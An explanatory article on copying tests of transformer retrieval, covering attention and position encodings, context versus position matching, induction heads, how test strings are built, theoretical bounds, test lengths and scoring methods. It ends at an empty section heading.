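# Long-sequence copying tests of transformer retrieval

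## What the copying test asks of a model

In a copying test, a language model receives a string of symbols and must reproduce it exactly. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most current ones are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The test predates transformers. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) describes networks that learned to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors and then had to copy sequences of 30 and 50. Researchers now test transformers in much the same way, by training them on short strings, testing them on long ones, and looking at where the copies go wrong.

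### One step at a time

Language models read and write text as tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and in many copying experiments each letter is one token. To test copying on the string g h r c p t, the experimenter gives the model a start marker, the six letters, and a copy marker that shows where the string ends and copying begins. The model must then write g, h, r, c, p, t and an end marker. The string in the prompt is called the source string. With a released chatbot, an instruction and a pair of delimiters replace the markers.

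The model predicts one token at a time, adding each to the input before predicting the next. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, state the rule for a single step: with *i* letters written out of *n*, the correct output is letter *i* + 1 if *i* is less than *n*, and the end marker if *i* equals *n*. Wrong letters also join the input, so one mistake can make every later prediction wrong.

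### Attention, position and memory

To make a prediction, a transformer has to get information from earlier tokens to the current one, and it does this with attention. The model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with the key $k_j$ of each token *j* so far, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

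$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the key vectors. If almost all the weight lands on one token, the sum is close to that token's value, and the model has in effect retrieved it. A transformer runs many of these operations, called attention heads, side by side and in successive layers, so that later heads can use what earlier heads retrieved. For copying, the weight has to land on the right source letter at every step.

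Nothing in the sum depends on order. Shuffle the earlier tokens along with their keys and values and the output stays the same, which is why transformers usually include a position encoding, the part that tells attention where tokens stand. Four options come up again and again in copying research:

- RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues proposed in *RoFormer* (2021), rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the match score between two tokens only through the distance between them.
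- ALiBi comes from Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*. It subtracts a penalty from each score in proportion to distance, which favours recent tokens. Every head has its own fixed slope; with eight heads the slopes run 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256.
- Hard-ALiBi replaces the gradual penalty with a cutoff. Some heads see only a fixed number of the most recent tokens, while others see everything and get no position signal. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, designed it with copying in mind.
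- NoPE is no position encoding at all.

With the last option, a language model can still infer position because its attention only runs backwards. A head that spreads its weight evenly over all *t* tokens so far gives the start marker a share of 1/*t*, which shrinks as the text grows. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that the first layer of such a model can recover each token's absolute position. The proof doesn't show that training finds this solution, and the choice of encoding affects copying a good deal once source strings exceed the training length, meaning the longest source string used in training.

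A transformer keeps the keys and values of every token it has processed, so its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues define a fixed-state model as one that updates a state of constant size each time a token arrives and computes its output from that state alone. The class includes the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, and newer state-space models such as Mamba. When the copy marker arrives, a transformer can still access the whole source string, but a fixed-state model can use only what its state has retained. A long enough string exceeds the capacity of that state.

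### Two ways to find the next letter

To continue a partial copy, a model has to identify which source token comes next. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two natural ways to do this. In context matching, the model searches the source for the last few tokens it wrote and copies the token that follows them. In position matching, the model works out how many tokens it has already written and copies the source token at the next position.

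Context matching and position matching both copy g h r c p t correctly. After the model has written g h r, context matching finds "h r" in the source and copies the letter after it, c. Position matching counts the three letters written so far and copies the fourth letter of the source, also c. At the end, context matching finds "p t" followed by the copy marker, which a model can learn to treat as the cue to stop.

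Changing two letters gives g h r g h t, in which the pair "g h" occurs twice. The table shows both procedures at each step of a correct copy, with context matching limited to the last two letters.

| Written so far | Context to match | What follows it in the source | Next by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | copy marker | no letters to match yet | letter 1: g |
| g | g | h (both times) | letter 2: h |
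| g h | g h | **r or t** | letter 3: r |
| g h r | h r | g | letter 4: g |
| g h r g | r g | h | letter 5: h |
| g h r g h | g h | **r or t** | letter 6: t |
| g h r g h t | h t | copy marker | stop |

Context matching has no way to choose between r and t at the two forks. If it takes t at the first fork, the next context is "h t", which leads to the copy marker, so the copy ends as g h t with three letters missing. If it takes r at the second, the copy keeps repeating g h r until it happens to take t. Attention also covers the copy as well as the source, and by the second fork the copy already contains "g h" followed by r. A matcher that weights all earlier occurrences equally therefore has two matches for r, the wrong letter, and only one for t.

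A longer context of three letters settles the second fork, because "r g h" occurs only once. At the first fork, only two letters exist so far, so the model also has to treat the copy marker as equivalent to the start marker and match "copy marker, g, h" to the beginning of the source. It needs the same equivalence to write the first letter. Whatever the length of the context, a longer repeated stretch makes the next letter ambiguous again. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive tokens. Context matching on *n* tokens is safe if the source repeats no n-gram, and Jelassi and colleagues proved that under this condition a small transformer can copy very long strings.

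Repeats do not interfere with position matching, but the distance the model must look back depends on the length of the string. If the tokens of the example are numbered from 0 at the start marker, the source letters are at 1 to 6, the copy marker is at 7, and the copy begins at 8. When the model is about to write the third letter, its latest token is at 9 and the letter it needs is at 3, six places back. When it is about to write the sixth, its latest token is at 12 and the letter it needs is at 6, again six places back. The distance stays the same throughout a copy because it equals the length of the source string, so a model that has learned to look six places back fails on a string of seven letters.

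Encodings such as RoPE make it easy to look back by a fixed distance but give no direct help when the distance depends on the prompt, as it does in copying. Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on distance can copy every string of zeros and ones up to length five. Copying becomes possible with RoPE and two layers. One way is to measure each letter's position from the marker before it. The third source letter is three places after the start marker, and the third copied letter is three places after the copy marker. If the first layer records these offsets, the second can look for the source token whose offset is one larger than that of the latest copied letter. Guo and colleagues built a two-layer transformer on this principle. Its lookup also finds the end of the source, so the model can stop at the right point.

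### Induction heads

The simplest form of context matching uses a context of one token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that do this, called induction heads. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B.

Two heads in different layers together produce this behaviour. The first, a previous-token head, adds to each token a record of the one before it. In g h r c p t, the c then carries the information "preceded by r". When the model has just written r, the induction head in a later layer attends to c because of that record and copies it to the output. The rule works for any A and B, so a model can copy a random string it has never seen. Olsson and colleagues stress that this distinguishes the rule from a memorised table of common letter sequences.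 They identify induction heads by feeding a model a repeated sequence of random tokens, which is almost a copying test in itself.

There is good causal evidence that models rely on induction heads. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) disabled these heads in models that had to copy strings without repeated tokens. Accuracy on forward copying fell sharply, to zero in models they had fine-tuned for the task, while accuracy on backward copying barely fell.

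That experiment used strings on which context matching cannot go wrong. On strings full of repeats, trained transformers seem to combine the two procedures. Wen and colleagues trained a small two-layer RoPE model on strings of zeros and ones up to length 100 and examined its attention on a string it had miscopied. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the source string, as position matching would require, and some followed diagonal patterns typical of induction heads. In the last layer, attention went to the correct symbols but also, at regular intervals, to wrong symbols near them. An attention map is weaker evidence than disabling a head and seeing the copy fail, but a mixture of the two procedures would explain their finding that copying gets worse with both length and repetition.

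### Why anyone would use so simple a task

Copying is a large part of what language models do. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) calculated that about 60% of the tokens in a popular training corpus had already appeared within the same stretch of roughly 4,000 tokens. Models copy when they quote a document, repeat a variable name or carry a result from their reasoning into the final answer. A single wrong character in a configuration value or a commit hash can break a program and is hard to spot by eye.

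The copying task has practical advantages over most other tests. The right answer is known in advance, so a program can score any output without a human judge. New cases are easy to make with a random number generator. The experimenter also controls both what the model sees in training and what it is tested on. Jelassi and colleagues use longer strings to find out whether a model has learned a general copying rule or only how to copy strings of the lengths it was trained on, since the two can't be told apart at those lengths. The experimenter can raise the difficulty in steps as small as they like, by making the strings longer or more repetitive, until a very rare error becomes constant.

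The copying test measures retrieval from the prompt, so random strings also serve to rule out recitation of training data, which researchers call "copying" too. A model that recites a famous poem after seeing the first line is drawing on its weights, and the rest of the poem need not be in the prompt. A random string of 20 letters is one of about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, so a model cannot be reciting it from training data. With ordinary prose, recitation and retrieval are hard to separate, because a model that has lost its place in the source can often guess the next word.

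### The question about rare mistakes

Models also occasionally miscopy strings of ordinary length. A copying error on a string no longer than those seen in training is an in-range mistake. Veitsman and colleagues asked several Llama and Qwen models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens made of scrambled Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless Latin filler text. They compared each copy with its original and marked every point where correct copying gave way to an error. Almost all of these points fell on a token that had more than one possible successor in the paragraph, where context matching would be expected to become ambiguous. They found no other pattern in when the errors occurred. Such errors fit the description of an attention glitch, a sporadic retrieval error by a transformer that otherwise performs the task correctly.

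In-range mistakes are hard to study because they are rare. If a model miscopies one string in 10,000, it takes a million copies to collect about a hundred errors. Strings far beyond the training length produce that many in minutes, but they help explain in-range mistakes only if both kinds of error have the same cause. They might, because a longer string has more places where the model could continue from the wrong place, so the same weakness could show up more often. But a long string might instead break something that works well at familiar lengths, for example by pushing the position encoding to distances that never occurred in training.

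## Choosing the strings to copy

A string can be hard to copy because it is long or because it repeats itself, and the experimenter has to control length and repetition separately. A model can copy a 1,000-token string that doesn't repeat itself with little more than an induction head, but to copy a repetitive string of the same length, it has to track how many tokens it has already written.

The methods below for choosing strings differ in how much context a model needs to copy by context matching. None of them interferes with position matching.

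### Recipes for source strings

The easiest strings to copy have no repeated tokens. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) made such strings by drawing tokens without replacement from an alphabet of 100. Each token has a single successor, so a context of one token is enough to determine the next. Both copying methods work on these strings. They are useful for checking that a model has a working induction head, but they can't be longer than the alphabet. Veitsman and colleagues therefore limited their strings to 50 letters and digits, so that they could compare unique and repeated tokens at equal lengths.

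Jelassi and colleagues draw a length, then draw each letter uniformly and independently from the 26 in the alphabet. Any string of more than 26 letters must repeat a letter, so a model can't reliably copy it by matching on a single letter. But stretches of five or six letters seldom repeat, so a model that matches on longer contexts can still copy almost everything. A high score on random letters is therefore not evidence that the model keeps track of position.

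With only two symbols, short contexts repeat constantly. Wen and colleagues make imbalanced binary strings by picking one of seven probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 for each string, then using it as the chance that each token is a particular one of the two symbols. At 0.95, context matching fails even when the context is fairly long. Any two positions hold the same symbol with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so two separate stretches of 20 tokens match about 14% of the time, compared with about one time in a million when both symbols are equally likely.

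Recursive-flip strings are a hard test of whether a model can keep its place, because they defeat context matching at any fixed context length. Each string starts as one random token. Each round takes the string so far, adds a random token, and adds the string again. Starting from 0 and adding 1, then 0, then 1 gives 010, then 0100010, then 010001010100010. After ten rounds the string has 2,047 tokens, and the first 1,023 are identical to the last 1,023. A context matcher that has just written those 1,023 tokens can't determine whether to write the middle token or stop unless its context is longer than that. Another round would roughly double the context it needs. The strings are a weak test of storage, because a 2,047-token string depends on only 11 random choices and a model could in principle store it in very little memory.

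To vary repetition gradually, Wen and colleagues repeat a binary block of 4 to 10 tokens until the string is 1,000 tokens long, then flip each token independently with a fixed probability *f*. A block of *m* tokens stays intact with probability (1 − *f*)^*m*. For a block of eight, that is 92% when *f* is 0.01 and 0.4% when *f* is 0.5, which makes the string random. Only the flips distinguish one repetition of the block from another, and lowering *f* removes them gradually without changing the string's length or alphabet. Between flips, a model can't find its place by matching context. If it skips a whole block there, it still writes the right tokens, and the mistake shows only at the next flip or, if no flips remain, in the total length. The three frontier models that Wen and colleagues tested this way copied less accurately as more blocks stayed intact.

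Guo and colleagues build strings by drawing a letter, repeating it a random number of times, and drawing again. A switch probability *p* sets the average run length at 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, the letters are uniformly random. When *p* is about 0.01, runs average 100 letters, and as *p* approaches zero, the whole string becomes a single letter. Within a run, any context shorter than the part already written is the same at every step, so context matching can't find the end of the run. In a string of one letter, the difficulty is stopping at the right length, since the next letter is always the same.

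Both copying methods work on natural text, but when its retrieval is uncertain, a model can also use clues from grammar and topic to guess the next word. Jelassi and colleagues compared passages from C4, a large collection of web pages, with shuffled versions of the same passages. Shuffling the words removes those clues but keeps the same words in the same numbers. Both the transformers and the fixed-state models did worse on the shuffled text.

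Shuffled words can be harder to copy than random letters. Jelassi and colleagues found that the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia transformer copied uniform random letters with almost 100% exact-match accuracy but did much worse on shuffled words. One possible reason is that shuffled text still repeats common words such as "the", each time followed by something different. This would cause errors in a model that finds its place by matching a single word, but not in one that matches several. Similarly, Veitsman and colleagues found that the models that made mistakes on scrambled Lorem Ipsum, mostly at ambiguous tokens, perfectly copied passages from April 2025 research papers.

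However the strings are generated, their intended pattern must hold in tokens as well as in characters. A released model may treat 0101 as one token, which shortens the string and changes its pattern of repeats. Wen and colleagues used the letters a and b for their imbalanced strings because every tokenizer in the test kept them apart. For recursive-flip strings, they replaced 0 and 1 with 000 and 111 wherever a tokenizer tended to merge single digits. Veitsman and colleagues put spaces between characters.

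### A transformer that copies by n-grams

Jelassi and colleagues determined the amount of repetition that context matching can tolerate by designing a two-layer transformer that copies by matching n-grams. It uses their Hard-ALiBi encoding, which limits some heads to a short window and leaves others unrestricted.

1. The first layer separates out the recent tokens. Its short-window heads average the vectors of the last one, two, three tokens and so on, up to *n* + 1. Multiplying an average by its window size turns it into a sum. Subtracting the sum over the last three tokens from the sum over the last four leaves the token three places back.
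2. The layer uses these recovered tokens to build a lookup table. Each source token gets a key made of the *n* tokens before it, and its value is the token itself.
3. During copying, the last *n* tokens that the model has written form the query.
4. A single head in the second layer compares the query with every key. The score is *n* if all the tokens match and lower if any of them differs. The model multiplies the scores by a large constant, so the softmax puts almost all the weight on the full match, and the head returns the token stored there.

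The first *n* letters need separate treatment because the model hasn't yet written a full n-gram to match. For these letters, the first layer adds a flag to each key and query that marks its distance from the start marker or the copy marker. The model can then match by position instead of context, so at the third step of the copy it looks up the third source token.

When the model copies g h r g h t with *n* = 3, the flags retrieve the first three letters, g, h and r. The query "g h r" then matches the key of the fourth letter, g. The next query, "h r g", leads to h, and "r g h" leads to t. With *n* = 2, the query at the third step would be "g h", which comes before both r and t, so the head would return an even mixture of the two.

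If the source repeats no n-gram, exactly one key matches at every step and the copy is perfect. Jelassi and colleagues concluded that this transformer's error rate is no higher than the chance that a source string contains a repeated n-gram. The result holds for any way of generating the strings, provided their length is between 2*n* and *D*ⁿ, where *D* is the size of the alphabet. Guo and colleagues point out that "error" here covers only the copied tokens, so the result doesn't guarantee that the model stops at the right place. The result is also about weights set by hand, and training may find different ones.

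### How likely is a repeat?

For uniform random strings, a short calculation gives the chance of a repeat. Pick two starting places in a string of length *L*. For the two n-grams to match, each of *n* tokens has to equal one particular symbol, which happens with probability 1/*D*ⁿ. This is true even if the two stretches overlap. There are fewer than *L*² pairs of starting places, and the chance that at least one pair matches can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. So

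$$P(\text{some n-gram repeats}) < \frac{L^2}{D^n}.$$

The table gives this bound for random letters from an alphabet of 26.

| Context length *n* | 50 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 | 57 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.084 |
| 6 | 0.000008 | 0.003 |

A bound above 1 is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. For strings of 1,000 letters, the bound first drops below 1 at *n* = 5, where it limits the error rate to 8.4%, and it falls to 0.3% at *n* = 6. The bound is about twice as high as necessary because *L*² counts every pair in both orders. Counting each pair once shows that around two in three strings of 1,000 letters contain a repeated four-letter stretch and around one in 24 contain a repeated five-letter stretch.

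With a binary alphabet, the same string length requires far more context. The bound for 1,000 tokens is still 0.95 at *n* = 20, falls to 0.06 at *n* = 24, and drops below 0.01 only at *n* = 27. Tests on random letters and random bits can therefore give opposite impressions of the same model.

Length has a smaller effect than alphabet size. If a string of random letters becomes 26 times longer, two more letters of context restore the original bound. Jelassi and colleagues use this fact to show that the width of their transformer needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string length. But the calculation applies only to uniformly random strings. A recursive-flip string is certain to contain a long repeat, so the guarantee is still true but vacuous.

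### How much context trained models use

Jelassi and colleagues then tested whether a trained transformer works like the one they had designed. They took a Hard-ALiBi model that had learned to copy uniform random letters and gave it strings in which they had overwritten one n-gram with a copy of another. The two occurrences were usually followed by different letters. Accuracy stayed roughly constant for repeats of up to four letters and began to fall at five.

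A model that matches on five letters would behave this way. It could use the fifth letter of context to distinguish two occurrences of a repeated four-letter stretch, but it would have no way to distinguish two occurrences of a five-letter stretch. The researchers also calculated how often a perfect n-gram copier would succeed on uniform strings of various lengths, and the trained model's accuracy was close to that of a 5-gram copier, which supports this reading.

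The evidence is behavioural, since the researchers didn't disable the heads involved. Five is probably not a special number. The best version of the model had six heads with short windows, and in the hand-built design, matching on five tokens requires windows of one to six tokens. The training data may also have contributed. For their tests on longer strings, Jelassi and colleagues trained the model on strings of at most 50 letters, and fewer than one in 4,700 of those would contain a repeated five-letter stretch. A model that already matches on five letters makalmost no errors on such data, so further training would do little to teach it to use longer contexts or match by position.

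This could explain both in-range mistakes and long-string errors. A model that matched five letters perfectly would encounter a repeated five-letter sequence in about one in 11,000 random strings of 50 letters, and in about one in 24 of 1,000 letters. It would fail rarely at familiar lengths and more often at long ones, for the same reason. Real models may not behave this way, because a trained model can also fail to find an unambiguous match.

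The choice of training strings affects which copying method a model learns. Wen and colleagues trained transformers on uniform binary strings of 1 to 100 tokens. The models copied uniform strings perfectly but did badly on imbalanced ones of comparable length, which suggests that they had learned to match contexts. When the researchers trained models on imbalanced strings for long enough, the models copied all the other kinds of string in the study almost perfectly too. Training on such repetitive strings evidently teaches a model something more general than context matching, but the models still failed beyond the training length with every standard position encoding tested.

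### Why theory separates unique from repeated tokens

Zhou and colleagues proposed a general explanation for why transformers extrapolate on some tasks but not others. They started from RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program has no loops or branches. Each line either transforms every token separately or performs a selection and averaging step like attention. Writing a RASP program for a task shows that a transformer could do it.

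Some RASP programs are hard to learn, so Zhou and colleagues defined a restricted version, RASP-L. Its most important restriction is that a program may not add, subtract or divide positions, though it may check which of two positions comes first and may move one place forward or back. They ruled out this arithmetic because a model might learn position vectors that support it on strings of 20 tokens but not on strings of 50. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to extrapolate if a short RASP-L program solves the task at all lengths and the training data is varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only within the training range.

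Copying unique tokens has a one-line solution because the language's standard library includes an induction head. Copying repeated tokens has no such solution because the model must calculate which position to look at. Zhou and colleagues tested both cases with six-layer transformers that learn a separate vector for each position. Models trained on strings of up to 40 unique tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. With an alphabet of two tokens, the models failed to extrapolate to longer strings.

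The experiment compares two extremes: strings drawn from an alphabet of 100 without repeats, and strings drawn from an alphabet of two, which consist almost entirely of repeats. The random letter strings used by Jelassi and colleagues fall in between and show that a repeated token does little harm on its own. Copying starts to suffer when the repeated stretch is as long as the context the model uses.

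RASP-L is not precise enough for anyone to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, solved this problem with a version of C-RASP, a language based on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there, count the earlier positions with some property, add or subtract counts, and compare them. For example, to find out whether a string contains "ab", a program marks every b directly after an a, counts the marks, and answers yes if there is at least one mark.

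Huang and colleagues let a program use position in two ways. It can look back a fixed short distance, as the example does, and it can use regular patterns such as odd and even positions. It can't compute that it needs token 437 and then fetch it.

They proved a guarantee about an idealised form of training that produces a series of transformers with longer and longer context windows. A transformer with window *n* must give the right answer on every input up to length *n*/2. Among the transformers that do so, the procedure picks one with nearly the lowest complexity, a score that combines such things as the number of layers, the size of the weights, and the attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program of the permitted kind solves the task, then from some window size onwards every transformer in the series is correct on inputs up to its full window length. A program of this kind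 can express an induction head, so the guarantee covers copying strings of unique tokens.

Under the restrictions on position, a transformer can't copy arbitrary strings once they are long enough. To prove this, suppose that one person knows the first half of the input, which holds the source string, and another has to work out what the model does in the second half. Attention can sort the source tokens into only a fixed number of groups, so the second person needs only a summary of each group. The message containing these summaries grows with the logarithm of the input length. A random binary string of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 bits. Doubling its length doubles the information to be copied but adds only a constant amount to the message, so the message can't hold all the information in a long enough string.

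Huang and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. They trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150 tokens. Copying extended easily to longer inputs when the strings had no repeated tokens, but with difficulty when they did. Only the longest range is a clean test, because the researchers chose model settings that performed well up to length 100. Across this and 24 other tasks, the existence of a C-RASP program was a good predictor of success. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the approach the most predictive one known but lists several remaining problems.

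The assumptions are strong, however. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the guarantees depend on an idealised learning model. Ordinary training uses only a sample of the possible strings and doesn't search for the least complex solution. The proofs cover learned position vectors and NoPE, but not RoPE or ALiBi, although Veitsman and colleagues found that small RoPE models followed the same pattern. The theory also doesn't give the training length at which the guarantee takes effect. For copying with repeats, it predicts failure once test strings are sufficiently longer than the training strings, so a model might still copy strings twice the training length.

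Large pretrained models also don't fit the simple division into easy and hard tasks. Veitsman and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen models copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly up to length 50. The same models often failed to return the token after the first occurrence of a repeated one, although a C-RASP program exists for that task. The copying result doesn't contradict the theory, since 50 tokens is far below the lengths these models are trained on. But the two results mean that the existence of a program is a poor guide to how well a pretrained model performs a task at familiar lengths.

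Neither framework is much help in understanding mistakes on strings within the training range. Zhou and colleagues consider models that perform almost perfectly on their training distribution, so miscopying one familiar string in 10,000 falls within the small error they set aside. Huang and colleagues assume a perfect fit, which rules out such mistakes.

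## Setting the lengths and scoring the copies

A model that copies strings of 50 letters may fail at 500 for any of three reasons. The string may be longer than any of its copying examples. The string and its copy together may be longer than any text the model processed in training. Or both lengths may be familiar, but copying 500 letters gives the model ten times as many chances to make a mistake. Only the last reason also causes mistakes at familiar lengths, so an experimenter who uses long strings to study those mistakes has to distinguish among the three.

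### Three meanings of "too long"

Transformers can fail to copy strings outside their training lengths even when all the strings are short. Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, trained the original transformer architecture to copy strings of 11 to 15 binary symbols. The 28,000 training strings made up 44% of all possible strings of those lengths. The model copied new strings of 11 to 15 symbols perfectly, but it copied none of the strings of 16 to 20 symbols and only 62.6% of those with ten or fewer. Since shorter strings should be easier, the model had probably learned to write outputs of a certain length. In translation, models trained on long sentences likewise turned short ones into outputs up to ten times too long.

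The context window is the number of tokens a model processes at once. A copying example contains the source string, its copy and three markers, so a string of n letters takes 2n + 3 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues trained on strings of up to 50 letters in windows of 420 tokens and tested on strings of up to 1,000 letters. Strings of 51 to 208 letters are longer than any in training but still fit in the window with their copies. From 209 letters, the end of the copy runs past the window, and a 1,000-letter string takes 2,003 tokens.

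In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) pretrained a transformer on web text in windows of 4,096 tokens, with no special copying examples, and then gave it passages followed by their copies. With passages of 2,048 tokens, which just fit in the window alongside their copies, it predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens correctly. With passages of 4,096 tokens, the whole copy lay beyond the window and accuracy fell to 33%.

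Errors on a long string that is within both limits are in-range mistakes by definition, however many there are.

Test lengths should therefore come in close pairs on either side of each limit. For the 420-token setup, a reasonable set is 10, 25, 40, 50, 51, 60, 80, 120, 180, 208, 209, 300, 450, 700 and 1,000. If accuracy changes between 50 and 51, or between 208 and 209, the limit is the likely cause. Elsewhere the lengths can grow by a constant factor, since adding 50 letters to a 50-letter string doubles the opportunities for error but adding them to a 950-letter string barely changes them. Exact lengths are better than bands because a score for a band, such as the 62.6% that Variš and Bojar report for strings of up to ten symbols, doesn't show which lengths failed.

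An experimenter testing a released model usually knows its context window but not the longest string it learned to copy. Veitsman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine their models' pretraining data to find out which lengths were familiar.

### Packing several examples into one window

A 50-letter example takes 103 tokens. If each training window held one example, the model would never train on positions past 103, and a test on 60 letters would exceed both the training length and the trained positions. Jelassi and colleagues avoided this by packing as many examples as fit into each window. With lengths drawn evenly from 1 to 50, an average example takes 54 tokens, so a 420-token window holds seven or eight and the model trains at every position.

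Even with packing, the model only has to look back as far as the length of the source string, which is at most 50 places in this training. Unless the experimenter blocks attention between examples, the model also sees tokens from earlier examples and has to learn to ignore them. A test string of 200 letters then requires it to retrieve a token from 200 places back, and it never had to retrieve anything from that distance in training. How much this hurts accuracy depends on the position encoding.

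Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. They added a random number to all the position indices of each training input, so that every position vector needed in the test got some training. The model still copied strings without repeated tokens perfectly at the longer lengths, but it got worse on strings with repeats, which untrained position vectors can't explain.

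Joining short examples can partly replace long ones. Variš and Bojar joined translated sentences of 11 to 30 tokens into training examples of 51 to 60, and models trained on these translated sentences of that length almost as well as a model trained on sentences that were originally that long. Joining sentences of ten tokens or fewer worked less well. The benefit may not carry over to packed copying examples, because those are separate tasks with markers between them, whereas the joined sentences formed a single long output. Even so, a maximum string length doesn't describe a training setup on its own, so researchers also need to report the size of the window and what else was in it.

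### Four ways to score a copy

Exact-match accuracy counts a copy as correct only if it contains no errors. Token accuracy gives partial credit, usually by comparing the copy with the source position by position. Either measure can include or leave out the end marker. The table applies these rules to five outputs for the source g h r c p t.

| Output before the end marker | Exact match, first six letters only | Exact match, end marker included | Letters right, place by place | Errors after alignment |
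|---|---|---|---|---|
| g h r c p t | yes | yes | 6 of 6 | none |
| g h r c p t c p t | yes | **no** | 6 of 6 | 3 insertions |
| g h r k p t | no | no | 5 of 6 | 1 substitution |
| g h c p t | no | no | **2 of 6** | 1 deletion |
| g h r | no | no | 3 of 6 | 3 deletions |

Leaving out one letter makes four of the six places wrong, because every later letter is one place early. A copy that breaks off halfway scores better. Place-by-place accuracy therefore depends heavily on where a letter goes missing. The second row is a termination error, which a score limited to the first six letters does not detect.

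Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, replaced the single exact-match score with four checks: whether the output differs from the source at all, whether it is too short, whether it is too long, and whether it departs from the source before either one ends. They trained small transformers on strings of 31 to 40 symbols. On longer strings the exact-match error rate quickly approached 100%, but most of the copies were correct until they stopped too early. The models that scored zero on strings of 16 to 20 symbols in Variš and Bojar's test could also have been copying correctly until they stopped too early.

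Exact match can also make gradual progress look sudden. When Jelassi and colleagues trained Mamba, a state-space model, on strings of up to 300 letters, its exact-match score rose sharply late in training, while its accuracy on individual letters improved smoothly. If errors are independent, raising letter accuracy from 97% to 99.97% raises exact match on 300 letters from 0.01% to 91%.

Teacher forcing scores each next token after giving the model the correct preceding ones, so a mistake can't spread. It therefore measures single retrieval steps well but is a poor guide to whether the model can produce a full copy. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested a linear-attention model on retrieving short items hidden in long texts. It predicted 92% of answer tokens correctly under teacher forcing but, on a slightly different mix of tasks, produced only 46% of answers in full. Small per-token error rates can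 account for a gap of that size. If an answer has eight tokens and the model gets each right 92% of the time, it gets the whole answer right about half the time.

For exact match, however, the two procedures agree. If a model always writes its most probable token, it produces a perfect copy exactly when all its teacher-forced predictions are right, including the end marker. This is because the model receives the same input under both procedures until the first error. A single teacher-forced pass therefore gives both the exact-match result and the position of the first error, and it is much faster than generating the copy token by token. The procedures differ only in what happens after that error, such as whether the model returns to the correct place in the text or repeats a passage until it reaches the length limit.

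### Correcting for guesses

Under teacher forcing, a model can score well on ordinary prose by guessing each token from the preceding words. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured this by removing the source passage and scoring the model's predictions on the same text. Their pretrained linear-attention model got about 50% of the tokens right without the source, and at 4,096 tokens it did hardly any better with it. Without this control, a score of 50% would suggest that the model had copied half the passage.

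A rough correction is to estimate the share of unguessable tokens that the model retrieved. If accuracy is *A* with the source and *B* without it, that share is (*A* − *B*)/(1 − *B*). A model that scores 56% with the source and 50% without it has retrieved 12% of the tokens it couldn't guess.

The experimenter needs to measure the baseline separately for each model. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiment, copy training cut the no-source accuracy from 49.4% to 22.4%, presumably because the model had stopped relying on the wording. Subtracting the original model's baseline from the trained model's score would have understated how much the trained model retrieved.

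Guessing barely raises per-token accuracy on random letters, where a guess is right only one time in 26, but it can raise accuracy a lot on other artificial strings. If 95% of the tokens in a binary string are the same symbol, a model can score 95% by always writing that symbol. If a string consists of runs that average 100 letters, repeating the previous letter scores about 99% under teacher forcing. Only the few remaining tokens test retrieval, so they need to be scored separately. Exact match is much harder to inflate by guessing, because every token has to be right.

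### Finding where a copy went wrong

To classify errors, Veitsman and colleagues aligned each copy with its source using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, a 1970 method that biologists use to compare protein sequences. The algorithm rewards matching tokens and penalises mismatches and gaps. It fills in a grid whose cell (*i*, *j*) holds the best score for aligning the first *i* source tokens with the first *j* copied tokens. It computes each cell from three neighbouring cells, which correspond to pairing the latest two tokens, leaving the source token unpaired, or leaving the copied token unpaired. Tracing the best path back from the last cell labels every token as a match, substitution, deletion or insertion. If the source is g h r c p t and the copy is g h c p t, the alignment has five matches and one deletion, the r.

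Veitsman and colleagues analysed only outputs reasonably close in length to the source, because they were interested in plausible copies whose errors a user might overlook. Their finding that errors begin at ambiguous tokens therefore doesn't cover copies that were much too short or much too long.

Alignment can misplace errors in repetitive strings. Suppose the source is g h r g h t and the model takes the wrong continuation after "g h", so that it writes g h t. The best alignment has three matches and three deletions, but the deleted letters can be r g h from the middle or g h r from the beginning. Deleting g h r places the error before the first letter, which the model copied correctly. The first point of departure, where copy and source first differ, is unambiguously the third letter. It is safest to locate the first error by direct comparison and use alignment only to describe what came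 after it.

### What chance errors look like

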